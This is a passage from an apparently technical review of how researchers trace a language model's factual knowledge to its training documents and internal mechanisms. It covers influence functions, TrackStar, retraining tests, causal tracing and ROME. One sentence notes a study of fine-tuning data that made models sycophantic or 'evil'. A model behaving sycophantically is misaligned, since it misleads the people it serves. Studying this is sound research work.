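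Grosse and colleagues kept the Hessian in approximate form, using a method called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 16 trillion entries, while the two tables have 17 million in total. EK-FAC then estimates 4 million correction factors directly from gradients to recover some of the lost accuracy.

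They used this method to study models of up to 52 billion parameters, but included only the weights in the feed-forward layers. They limited the number of document gradients in two ways. First, they used BM25 to pick 10,000 candidate passages for each query, which misses influential passages that share few words with the query. Second, they scanned at least 10 million passages without a filter and used each passage's gradient for many queries, which avoids this bias but covers only a fraction of the pretraining data.

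One of their queries was "The first President of the United States was", with the completion "George Washington". For the largest model, one influential passage described the Thanksgiving days that Washington proclaimed in 1789 and 1795. The printed extract calls him president but never says he was the first, so if the estimate is right, the document influenced the answer without supporting it.

### TrackStar

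Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined several of these ideas in a method called TrackStar. It starts with the gradient of the loss for each training passage, and for each query with the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. It then processes every gradient in four steps:

1. *Optimiser correction.* Some weights have much larger gradients than others and would dominate a dot product. TrackStar divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, √*V*. The optimiser, the part of the training program that sets the size of each step, already keeps an estimate of *V* and makes a similar adjustment, so the corrected gradient is also closer to what training did to the weights.
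2. *Random projection.* TrackStar shortens the corrected gradient from billions of numbers to 2¹⁶, or 65,536. It can save this short version once and reuse it for every later query, whereas Grosse and colleagues had to recompute the passages' gradients for each new batch of queries.
3. *Mixed Hessian.* TrackStar builds a table *R* that stands in for the Hessian by mixing one table estimated from the training passages with another estimated from the test queries: *R* = λ*R*_eval + (1 − λ)*R*_train. It multiplies each short gradient by *R*^(−1/2), so a dot product of two gradients includes the full inverse of *R*.
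4. *Unit normalisation.* TrackStar rescales each result to a length of 1. The dot product of two such lists is the cosine of the angle between them, and this is the passage's score.

The mixing addresses a problem specific to sets of similar queries. If every query follows a template such as "is located in the following country", passages that resemble the template rank highest whatever the query is about. TrackStar uses the queries' table to identify the parts of the gradient that all the queries share, and reduces those parts. When searching the whole training corpus, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues set λ to 0.99, which gave the queries' table nearly all the weight. A passage's score for a query about Paris therefore depends partly on which other queries the researcher put in the set.

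Normalisation keeps long or unusual passages from ranking high for every query. Suppose gradients have only two components and the query's gradient is (1, 0). A passage with the gradient (5, 12) has a dot product of 5 with the query's gradient, while a passage with the gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 2. The first passage therefore ranks higher, although most of its effect is unrelated to the query. After normalisation, the first passage scores 0.38 and the second scores 1. However, normalised scores can only rank passages, whereas the influence function also estimated how much the loss would rise if a passage were removed.

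Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion parameters and all of its pretraining data, 160 billion tokens of web text in 365 million passages. They shortened each passage's gradient by projecting it to 65,536 numbers, and the saved gradients took up 87 terabytes. The method compared each query with every passage, so it needed no keyword filter, which might have excluded an influential passage. It still relied on a single trained model, and shortening the gradients made the results worse. For the largest model, results were still improving as the projection grew, but the researchers stopped at 65,536 numbers because of memory limits.

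### What the formula estimates in a real network

Approximating the Hessian is a practical problem. A more basic one is that the derivation assumes a single best set of weights and a training run that has reached it. A large network usually has many equally good sets of weights, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ along the Hessian's diagonal so that an inverse exists. (This λ has nothing to do with TrackStar's mixing weight.)

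Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with actual retraining and divided the discrepancy into five parts:

1. The *warm-start gap* arises because retraining from scratch may end at quite different weights, whereas the formula describes a small move from the current ones.
2. The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the current weights.
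3. The *non-convergence gap* arises because the model was not at a minimum, so training it again also shows the effect of training for longer.
4. The *linearisation error* comes from extrapolating along a straight line.
5. The *solver error* comes from computing the inverse only roughly.

The first three were the largest for every kind of neural network that Bae and colleagues tested, from image classifiers to a small language model. They use the word "gaps" instead of "errors" because each one reflects a change in the question being answered. In the example with three numbers, damping with λ = 1 would double the curvature from 1 to 2 and halve the predicted rise in the query loss to 0.5. That is a poor estimate of the effect of removing 6, but a reasonable one for a model held close to 3.

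They therefore defined the quantity that the damped formula does estimate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights that minimise

*D*(θ) − εL(*z*, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ stands for the weights at the end of training, whether or not they are at a minimum. *D* measures how far the model's predictions on the training data have moved from those it made with θˢ. The second term rewards a higher loss on *z*, which stands in for removing it, and the last term penalises any large change in the weights. In other words, the PBRF describes a finished model that someone has pushed to do worse on one example while changing as little else as possible.

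Influence estimates match the PBRF far better than they match retraining. For five networks trained on images of handwritten digits, the estimated changes in test loss had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with those from the PBRF, compared with −0.55 to 0.45 with those from retraining from scratch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that the original influence function performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as the reformulation. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF, not as an approximate influence on a retrained model.

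Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is harder to accept as an explanation of how a model acquired a fact, because such an explanation is a claim about a model that never read the document. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training. That would be a serious omission if large models build a recall circuit, as the small models studied by Zucchet and colleagues did. Influence functions are calculated around the final weights, so they would probably assign little influence to the early documents that led to the circuit.

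A score from one model may also reflect an accident of its training run, given the noise that Nadkarni and colleagues found between identical runs. Combining several models, as TRAK does, gives a better estimate of a document's average effect across runs, but that average may be wrong for the particular model someone is asking about. Researchers also usually have only one full training run of a large language model to study.

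### Documents that act together

Most attribution methods assume that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences. Park and colleagues point out that this assumption is built into the influence function, because a linear approximation is additive. The sum can be badly wrong, as the example with a thousand copies of each number shows. Removing one 6 is predicted to raise the query loss by 0.001, so removing all thousand should raise it by 1.0. The mean of the remaining numbers is 1.5, and the loss actually rises by 2.625, the same gap as with three numbers. The formula is almost exact for a single copy but underestimates the group's effect by more than half. Bae and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small network, where the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more examples.

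A factual answer usually traces back to a group of training passages. Grosse and colleagues express a passage's influence as the change in the log probability of an answer when training includes one more copy of the passage. A value of 1 would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. For eight queries they plotted, values above 0.1 were rare and none reached 1, so they concluded that the model had learned these answers from many passages collectively. A ranked list of ten passages would therefore leave out most of the causes, even if every score on it were right.

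Retraining can measure group effects directly. Datamodels, which Park and colleagues treat as a kind of oracle, trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a score for each example so that the scores predict the results. It can capture the effect of removing many documents at once, although it still predicts that effect by adding up the documents' individual scores. It may take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs, which rules it out for pretraining a language model.

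### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Influence functions usually start from one query, and its wording affects the result. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues argue in *Concept Influence* (2026) that using a single query makes the method favour documents with similar surface wording, even when the researcher cares about something more general. They instead choose a direction **v** in the model's activations that represents a concept. This direction can come from a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, or from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features people can often interpret. In the influence function, they replace the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the activation along **v**, so the score estimates how much a training example strengthens or weakens the concept on a given input.

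This takes about as long as an ordinary influence function, at 1,170 seconds for 1,000 training examples against 1,161. Kowal and colleagues show that dropping the Hessian and simplifying further gives much faster methods. One of them, which took 142 seconds, compares the model's activations on a training example's target response with its activations on the response it would have written, and measures the difference along **v**. Another took 57 seconds and measures only the activations on the training example. This second method can give a high score to text that the model would have written anyway, even though training on such text would change little. Kowal and colleagues also use sparse autoencoders to group similar training examples and score each group.

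Kowal and colleagues studied fine-tuning data that made models sycophantic or "evil", not data that taught them facts. Their method might help find what taught a model about capitals in general, but it is less obviously suited to finding what taught it that Paris is a capital, unless the model has a separate direction for that fact. The method also depends on a second explanation, the researcher's account of what **v** represents. If that account is wrong, the method will find documents that influence something else.

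## Do the traced documents cause the model to know the fact?

Training data attribution methods rank documents by scores that are only estimates. Researchers check these rankings in four main ways. They look for the fact in the top documents, compare the scores with the results of retraining on random subsets of the data, train the finished model a little further on the top documents, or retrain the model without them. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

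### Four tests of a ranked list

The test that takes the least compute is to check whether supporting documents rank near the top. A common measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting document, averaged over queries. If the first supporting documents for three queries rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the mean is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.45. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues measure recall at ten as the share of queries with at least one supporting document in the top ten. Neither measure involves changing the model, so a keyword search could get a perfect score with documents the model learned nothing from.

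Park and colleagues wanted to know whether a method's scores predict what would happen with different training data. Their linear datamodeling score takes three steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, such as 100 different halves, and train new models on each.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum serves as a prediction of how strongly a model trained on that subset will favour the answer.
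3. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results. A score of 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that they had no relation to the results.

Park and colleagues trained five models on each subset to average out differences between runs. That makes 500 training runs, which is practical for a small classifier but not for pretraining a language model.

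Adding up the scores also hides how training examples interact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that quite different interactions can produce the same individual scores. Suppose two documents together raise the log probability of an answer by 2. Either document alone might produce the whole gain, or the gain might require both. If a document's score is its average contribution over the two orders in which a researcher could add them, each document scores 1 in both cases. But removing one document would leave the gain unchanged in the first case and eliminate it in the second.

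Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues used a test that takes much less compute, which they call the tail-patch. They train the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. They average the result over the top ten passages for each query. The tail-patch measures what the model would learn from a passage now, which may differ from what it learned from that passage during training. If the model learned a fact thoroughly from a passage early on, another step on that passage may raise the probability very little.

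Retraining without the top documents comes closest to testing whether the model learned the fact from them. A large drop in accuracy is good evidence that it did, provided that removing the same number of random documents has less effect. If accuracy doesn't drop, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the fact from other documents too. Retraining takes so much compute that some researchers use it only to check a test that needs less. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), for example, relies mainly on the tail-patch and uses retraining from scratch to validate it.

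### The first benchmark for tracing facts

Akyürek and colleagues introduced the task of tracing a model's factual statements to the training examples it learned them from. To get examples with a known effect, they looked for facts that the language model mT5 did not know, then fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences that state them. They tested whether attribution methods could find the sentences that state each fact. The test used facts for which the right answer was not among the model's top three predictions before fine-tuning but was its top prediction afterwards.

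Scoring every sentence took too much computation, so the attribution methods ranked only a few hundred candidates per query. The candidates were every supporting sentence, the 100 best matches from the keyword method BM25, 100 sentences with the same answer and 100 random ones. A full search could have lowered the attribution methods' reciprocal ranks but not raised them, because it would have added competitors. BM25 still did better, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.776. TracIn, which adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints, scored 0.486 with checkpoints from fine-tuning.

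TracIn did better, at 0.624, with checkpoints from pretraining. The model had not yet learned these facts at that point, so the higher score is very unlikely to come from tracking how fine-tuning taught them. It may instead reflect a general resemblance between the queries and the sentences.

The result was the opposite on invented facts. Akyürek and colleagues gave each invented entity several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that matching words would be less useful. TracIn then ranked a supporting sentence first for every query, and 99.5% of its top ten sentences were supporting, compared with 52.0% for BM25. They think saturation explains part of the difference between real and invented facts, since the model may have partly known many of the real facts before fine-tuning.

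All these figures rest on the assumption that the labelled sentences are the true causes. Park and colleagues tested that assumption by retraining. Their method, TRAK, found fewer of the labelled sentences about real facts than BM25 did. But when they removed the documents TRAK selected from the fine-tuning data and trained again, accuracy on the facts fell more than when they removed the labelled sentences. A method can therefore score badly at finding sentences that support a fact and still find documents that affect the model's accuracy on it.

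### Support and influence come apart

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues measured this gap on a larger scale with TrackStar and their 8-billion-parameter model, using 5,415 facts. In the closed test, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they state, with an average of 2.5 supporting sentences per fact. In the whole-corpus test, they searched all of the model's pretraining data. Gecko is a separate network that finds texts with similar meanings.

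| Source of the top ten passages | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall at ten | Rise in the answer's probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Closed test* | | | |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | 0.41% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | 0.31% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | 0.90% |
| Labelled supporting sentences | – | – | 0.52% |
| *Whole-corpus test* | | | |
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.54% |
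| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | 2.11% |

The search methods found supporting text far more often than TrackStar did, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability more than twice as much as training on theirs. In the closed test, even training on the labelled supporting sentences raised it less than training on the text TrackStar retrieved.

The closed test shows which sentences would teach the model these facts, but it gives little evidence of how the model actually learned them, because the sentences did not come from its training corpus. The whole-corpus test gives more direct evidence, since the model had trained on every passage in it. However, nobody had labelled those passages, so another language model was used to classify whether they supported each fact. When the researchers checked its labels by hand, they found that 13% of the passages labelled as supporting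 did not support the fact, and 11% of those labelled as non-supporting did.

TrackStar and the tail-patch test both depend on gradients at the end of training, but this overlap doesn't fully explain TrackStar's advantage. If it did, the dot product of two gradients, with only the optimiser correction, should do even better, because it estimates the effect of one training step more directly than TrackStar's score does. Yet in the whole-corpus test, passages chosen by this dot product raised the answer's probability by only 0.04%. This method often picked long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Rescaling the gradients to equal length brought the figure to 1.95%, even before adding TrackStar's mixed Hessian. TrackStar's advantage is still only in predicting the effect of one extra training step, and Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues could not retrain the model to see what removing the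 passages would do.

The gap between the text that supports a fact and the text that influences the model seems to narrow as models improve. TrackStar ranked supporting sentences higher for larger models and for models later in training. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact.

### What the influential documents contain

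Most of TrackStar's top passages had some visible connection to the query. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 training passages, almost 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. The share that stated the fact was lower for the most common facts. Saturation may be one reason, since the model probably learned these facts early. Some queries were also faulty, such as one that asked which country "City" is in.

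Several kinds of non-supporting passage could plausibly help the model answer:

- *Text that makes an answer more likely in general.* If many passages mention New York, the model may be more inclined to name it whenever a question asks for a city.
- *Partial matches of a name.* For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may link the first name with Ethiopia and guess Addis Ababa.
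- *Facts one step away.* For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess.

Other passages look like errors. The top result for the city where Cadillac was founded was a notice about a gaming podcast. Repetition can also inflate a score, because the gradient of a passage combines the gradients of all its tokens. When the model wrongly answered "English" to a question about the language of the word "Présent", one influential passage was a notice about available languages, repeated over and over.

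TrackStar can also trace wrong answers. The 8-billion-parameter model got 1,592 queries wrong, and TrackStar found a passage supporting the model's answer in 28.5% of these cases. Many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the expected answer was Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. For most of the other wrong answers, the top passages only partly matched the query, which is consistent with the model guessing from names and frequencies.

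In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematics questions. They used EK-FAC influence functions on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to rank 5 million pretraining documents for 40 questions of each kind. They then looked for the answer in the 500 highest-ranked documents.

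| | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's figure for facts was probably lower because its questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened, were more obscure. The supporting documents were often in another language, such as Spanish or Portuguese, so a search limited to English would have missed them.

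A document that influenced one question about the slope of a line usually influenced the other slope questions too, and many of the top documents showed how to calculate a slope. Most factual questions had no such overlap, which is evidence that the influential documents for a fact are fairly specific to it rather than generally useful. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures rather than retrieving stored answers.

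The experiment provides less evidence about the facts whose answers did not appear, because the 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data and may not have included the documents from which the model learned a rare fact. Ruis and colleagues did check that influence scores can identify documents that matter. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, removing the most influential documents and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. But they did not retrain either model without its most influential pretraining documents.

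### Training a second model without the fact

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used pairs of pretrained models to check both the ranking and the assumption that the labelled sentences caused the model to know the fact. They used small GPT-2-type models, one trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The test facts came from BEAR, a multiple-choice benchmark of 7,731 facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept only facts whose two entities appear together at least ten times in the training text, which left 601 for Common Corpus and 3,221 for Wikipedia.

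For each of these facts that a full model had learned, they removed every sentence naming both entities. They also removed sentences naming only one of the two if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, since deleting every sentence about a frequently mentioned entity such as France would have removed too much of the corpus. They then trained a second model on the remaining text, with the same starting weights as the full model.

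A fact counted as learned from the removed sentences if the full model passed a test that the filtered model failed. To pass, a model had to give the correct statement a higher probability than every alternative. For example, "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" had to be more probable than the same sentence with any other country in place of Poland.

Filtering had surprisingly little effect on overall accuracy, which fell by 3.7 percentage points from 18.8% for Common Corpus and by 3.2 points from 20.5% for Wikipedia. Only 52 Common Corpus facts and 261 Wikipedia facts met both conditions. The net drop was small partly because the filtered models also gained facts. By these figures, the full Common Corpus model knew about 113 of its 601 facts, and the filtered model lost 52 of them but gained about 30 others. The full Wikipedia model knew about 660, and the filtered model lost 261 of them but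 gained about 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between the multiple-choice options. If the filtered model has hardly seen "Warsaw", for instance, that answer no longer competes with "Prague" in the question about the Czech capital.

They then tested three attribution methods on the facts that met both conditions: plain gradient comparison, TrackStar, and K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without its correction factors. Each method searched for the fact in 5 million sentences plus the removed sentences. To isolate the fact, they ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct statement minus its influence on a wrong one.

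At most 35% of the top ten sentences named both entities in the Common Corpus experiment, and at most 26% did in the Wikipedia one. That is far better than chance in a search of 5 million sentences, but low given that the second model failed to learn these facts without the removed text. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the entities and 19% named both. An overlapping 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to rescaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

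Not all the single-entity sentences should be counted as errors. The filter had removed many such sentences along with those naming both entities, so their removal may have contributed to the second model's failure. The experiment can show that the removed text mattered as a whole, but not how much of the effect came from sentences that state the fact and how much from sentences about only one of the entities.

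Some of the 52 and 261 facts may not depend on the removed text. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, and the two models in a pair saw their data in different orders. Nadkarni and colleagues found that even identical runs can disagree on individual facts. If the second model missed a fact by chance, an accurate attribution method would look worse than it is. The models were also small, and TrackStar's results suggest that larger ones may depend more on text that states the fact.

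### Why the standard loss hides a learned fact

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, planted facts in training data and changed one property of the data at a time. For their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a recent open model, on documents about made-up functions and sorting rules. One document might teach that a function called f2 always returns the value v2. The function names and values were new tokens, so before fine-tuning the model could not have known what f2 returns.

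They varied the number of documents per fact, *N*, and measured the share of a fact's *N* documents that appeared among the *N* highest-ranked ones. With one document per fact, TRAK scored about 0.9 on the made-up functions. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it scored below 0.1. EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and the other gradient methods never got above 0.35. Scores were worse when the data included distractors, which were documents in the same format as the test question, such as "The output of … is", but about functions that no question asked about. With distractors, TRAK scored zero or almost zero whatever the number of documents. On the sorting rules, no gradient method exceeded 0.32.

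BM25 did well throughout, because a unique name such as "f2" is easy to search for. The gradient methods were therefore missing a connection that was plain in the text. Yu and colleagues traced the problem to the loss function. They compared the gradient of the standard loss, −ln *p*, with that of the negative log-odds, −ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is again the probability of the correct next token:

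gradient of −ln *p* = (1 − *p*) × gradient of −ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The two gradients point in the same direction, but the standard one shrinks as the model becomes more confident. It is scaled by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the token. If the finished model gives "v2" a probability of 0.99 in a document that states the fact, this factor is 0.01. An unpredictable word elsewhere in the document, with a probability of 0.2, has a factor of 0.8. The document's gradient is an average over its tokens, so the token that states a well-learned fact can easily contribute much less than unrelated words.

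Yu and colleagues made two changes. They used the log-odds gradient, which removes the factor 1 − *p*, and they scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. In one test with distractors and 50 documents per fact, a method that only compares gradients had a recall of 0.01. The token change alone raised recall to 0.30, the new gradient alone raised it to 0.35, and both together raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all the settings, the two changes together improved six methods by 35 percentage points (TrackStar) to 72 points (the simple gradient comparison).

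Such a recovery is strong evidence that the information was already in the gradients. But the new score is harder to interpret than the old one. The model was trained on the standard loss, so the derivation of the influence function no longer justifies reading the score as an estimate of the effect of removing a document. One possible justification for the new score is that *p* was still low when the model first learned the fact from the document, and the log-odds gradient restores some of the signal that existed then.

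Retraining tests the changes without relying on this argument. Yu and colleagues applied the new gradient to the real facts from Akyürek and colleagues, removed the highest-ranked sentences from the fine-tuning data and trained again, averaging over eight runs. When they removed the most sentences, the drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, with both changes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Choosing only the top ten tokens made little difference here, perhaps because the relevant evidence was less concentrated. Both experiments used fine-tuning, and the planted facts had single-token answers, so it is still unclear how much the changes help with facts from pretraining. In ordinary use, nobody knows the right documents in advance, which makes it hard to choose how many tokens to count.

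### Missed causes or indirect evidence?

When an attribution method ranks few supporting documents at the top, it may have missed the documents that taught the model the fact, or the model may have learned much of the fact from text that does not state it.

The planted facts show that the methods miss causes. No other text in the data could have taught the model what f2 returns, yet the usual versions of the methods ranked unrelated documents higher. The larger accuracy drops on real facts also suggest this, since the older scores had missed sentences whose removal mattered. But planted facts cannot show how much indirect evidence contributes to ordinary knowledge. Researchers deliberately make them arbitrary, so a model cannot guess the output of f2 the way it can guess that a Dutch poet spoke Dutch without ever reading that he did.

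For ordinary facts, several experiments suggest that indirect evidence matters. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that named both entities of a fact, and the model still learned many of the facts. When Park and colleagues retrained their model, the examples TRAK chose mattered more than the labelled sentences. The tail-patch result is weaker support, because training on a passage can raise an answer's probability without teaching the model the fact. For example, the passage might make "English" a more likely answer to any question about a language.

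The most direct evidence comes from grammar. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked the sentences of a Wikipedia corpus by their influence on 15 grammatical patterns, such as the agreement of "themselves" with a plural subject. For each pattern, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that don't contain it, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained small models without them. Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The drop was larger than with random sentences for all 15 patterns and all five models they started from. Removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25 lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones.

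Influence functions can therefore find some of the indirect evidence a model uses, at least for grammar. Facts may be different. A grammatical rule applies to countless sentences and is closely related to other rules, whereas a model can learn when the Beinecke Library opened from little besides direct statements. A fact such as someone's native language is probably in between, since names and birthplaces are good clues.

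The same design could answer the question for facts. Researchers would create separate versions of the data by removing equal numbers of supporting sentences, influential sentences that do not state the fact, or matched random sentences, then pretrain several models on each version. If removing the supporting sentences damaged knowledge of the fact by far the most, the single-entity sentences at the top of current rankings would mostly be errors. If removing the other influential sentences did as much damage, a faithful list of sources for "Paris" would have to include documents that don't state the capital of France.

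## How does a model recall a fact, and can an account of the mechanism be tested?

A trained model asked for the capital of France has to get from "France" to "Paris" in a single pass through its layers. Researchers can repeat that pass thousands of times and change one internal value each time, so claims about recall take far less work to test than claims about training documents. When a change alters the answer, it is harder to tell what that proves about how the model recalls the fact in an unaltered run.

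Each layer updates every token's representation, the numbers that the model holds for that token. It adds one contribution from attention and one from its feed-forward part, which works on each token's representation separately. Only attention can therefore move information about France to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

### Repairing one part of a damaged run

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. It compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

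1. *Clean run.* The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. *Corrupted run.* They add random noise to the numbers for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer. The model will now probably fail to answer "Seattle".
3. *Restored run.* They add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the activation from the clean run. The model calculates everything after that point as usual.

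The effects are differences between the probabilities of the right answer:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

In an example with invented numbers, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 after "The capital of France is", and adding noise to "France" lowers it to 0.05, a total effect of 0.75. Restoring the representation of "France" at layer 15 raises the probability to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.45. Restoring the representation of "is" at the same layer raises it only to 0.06, an indirect effect of 0.01. Indirect effects are not shares of the total effect, because two representations can carry much of the same information. Restoring "France" at layer 16, for instance, might also have an indirect effect of 0.45, and the two effects at "France" would then add up to 0.90, more than the total.

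Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Representations at the end of the prompt in the last layers had large indirect effects, which is unsurprising so close to the answer. The new finding was an earlier site, at the last token of the subject, where restoring the representation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward contribution at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention contribution recovered 1.6.

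They also restored a representation at the subject while holding that token's feed-forward contributions at their corrupted values. Representations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, so that effect must have depended on the feed-forward layers above. Holding attention at its corrupted values made no such difference.

From this they proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in a representation of the subject and add properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. But the method adds noise only to the subject, so it finds where information about the subject passes and could easily miss the parts of the model that handle "is in downtown".

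To test whether these layers store facts in their weights, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats one weight matrix of a feed-forward layer, *W*, as a lookup table that turns a key *k* (the subject) into a value *v* (what the model recalls about it). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. Record the key that the layer computes at the last token of "Space Needle".
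2. Search for a value that makes the model answer "Paris".
3. Change *W* so that *Wk* = *v*, while disturbing what the table returns for other keys as little as possible.

In a test of 7,500 such false facts, the edited model nearly always preferred the new answer to the old one, including for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers. Causal tracing had identified the same place, so Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

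### Three steps from subject to answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model retrieves the right property from what it has stored. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" ("Apple"). In their account, the early layers add many properties of Beats Music to the representation at the last subject token. The relation, "is owned by", then reaches the last position of the prompt. Finally, the model uses the relation at that position to extract "Apple" from the subject's representation.

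| Step | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the subject | Set the early feed-forward contributions at the last subject token to zero | Words related to the subject become about 88% less common among those the representation favours; with attention set to zero, less than 30% |
| Arrival of the relation | Stop the last position from attending to the other words of the prompt | The answer's probability falls by 35–45%, at earlier layers than for the subject |
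| Extraction of the answer | Stop the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers | The answer's probability falls by up to 60% |

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the subject's representation into probabilities over the vocabulary, as the model does with its final layer. They took the top 50 tokens and measured what share appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose to almost half in the upper layers. But a model may not use all the information researchers can decode from its representations, a point Jin and Harrasse make in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* ("Decodable ≠ used"). A better test of the first step was to feed the later attention layers a version of the subject's representation from before the enrichment. This reduced successful extractions by up to 50%.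 Doing the same to the other words had a weaker effect.

An extraction counted as successful if the word an attention layer's contribution most favoured was the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, but for only 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject. Attention seems to do more than the copying that Meng and colleagues proposed. In the subject's representation just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the vocabulary's tokens, and attention moved it to first. For 30% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head (one unit of an attention layer) already linked the subject to the answer. Some of the stored knowledge may therefore be in attention, outside the layers that ROME edits.

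For almost a third of the prompts, however, no attention layer's contribution favoured the answer above all other words. The three steps describe what these models usually do, so anyone explaining a particular answer still has to check that case.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also help choose which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing results with editing success only on average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the early and middle layers that editing methods usually change, some as late as layers 16 to 20. ROME edits at layer 6 still achieved, on average, 99% of the greatest possible increase in the new answer's probability.

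Facts with stronger tracing effects at layer 6 were slightly harder to edit there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages probably make the result look stronger than it is. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation must have been between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also ran experiments that are less open to this objection, with three more editing methods and four more tasks, such as erasing a known fact or strengthening it. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to make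 the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, the task most like causal tracing. Even on that task, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing result.

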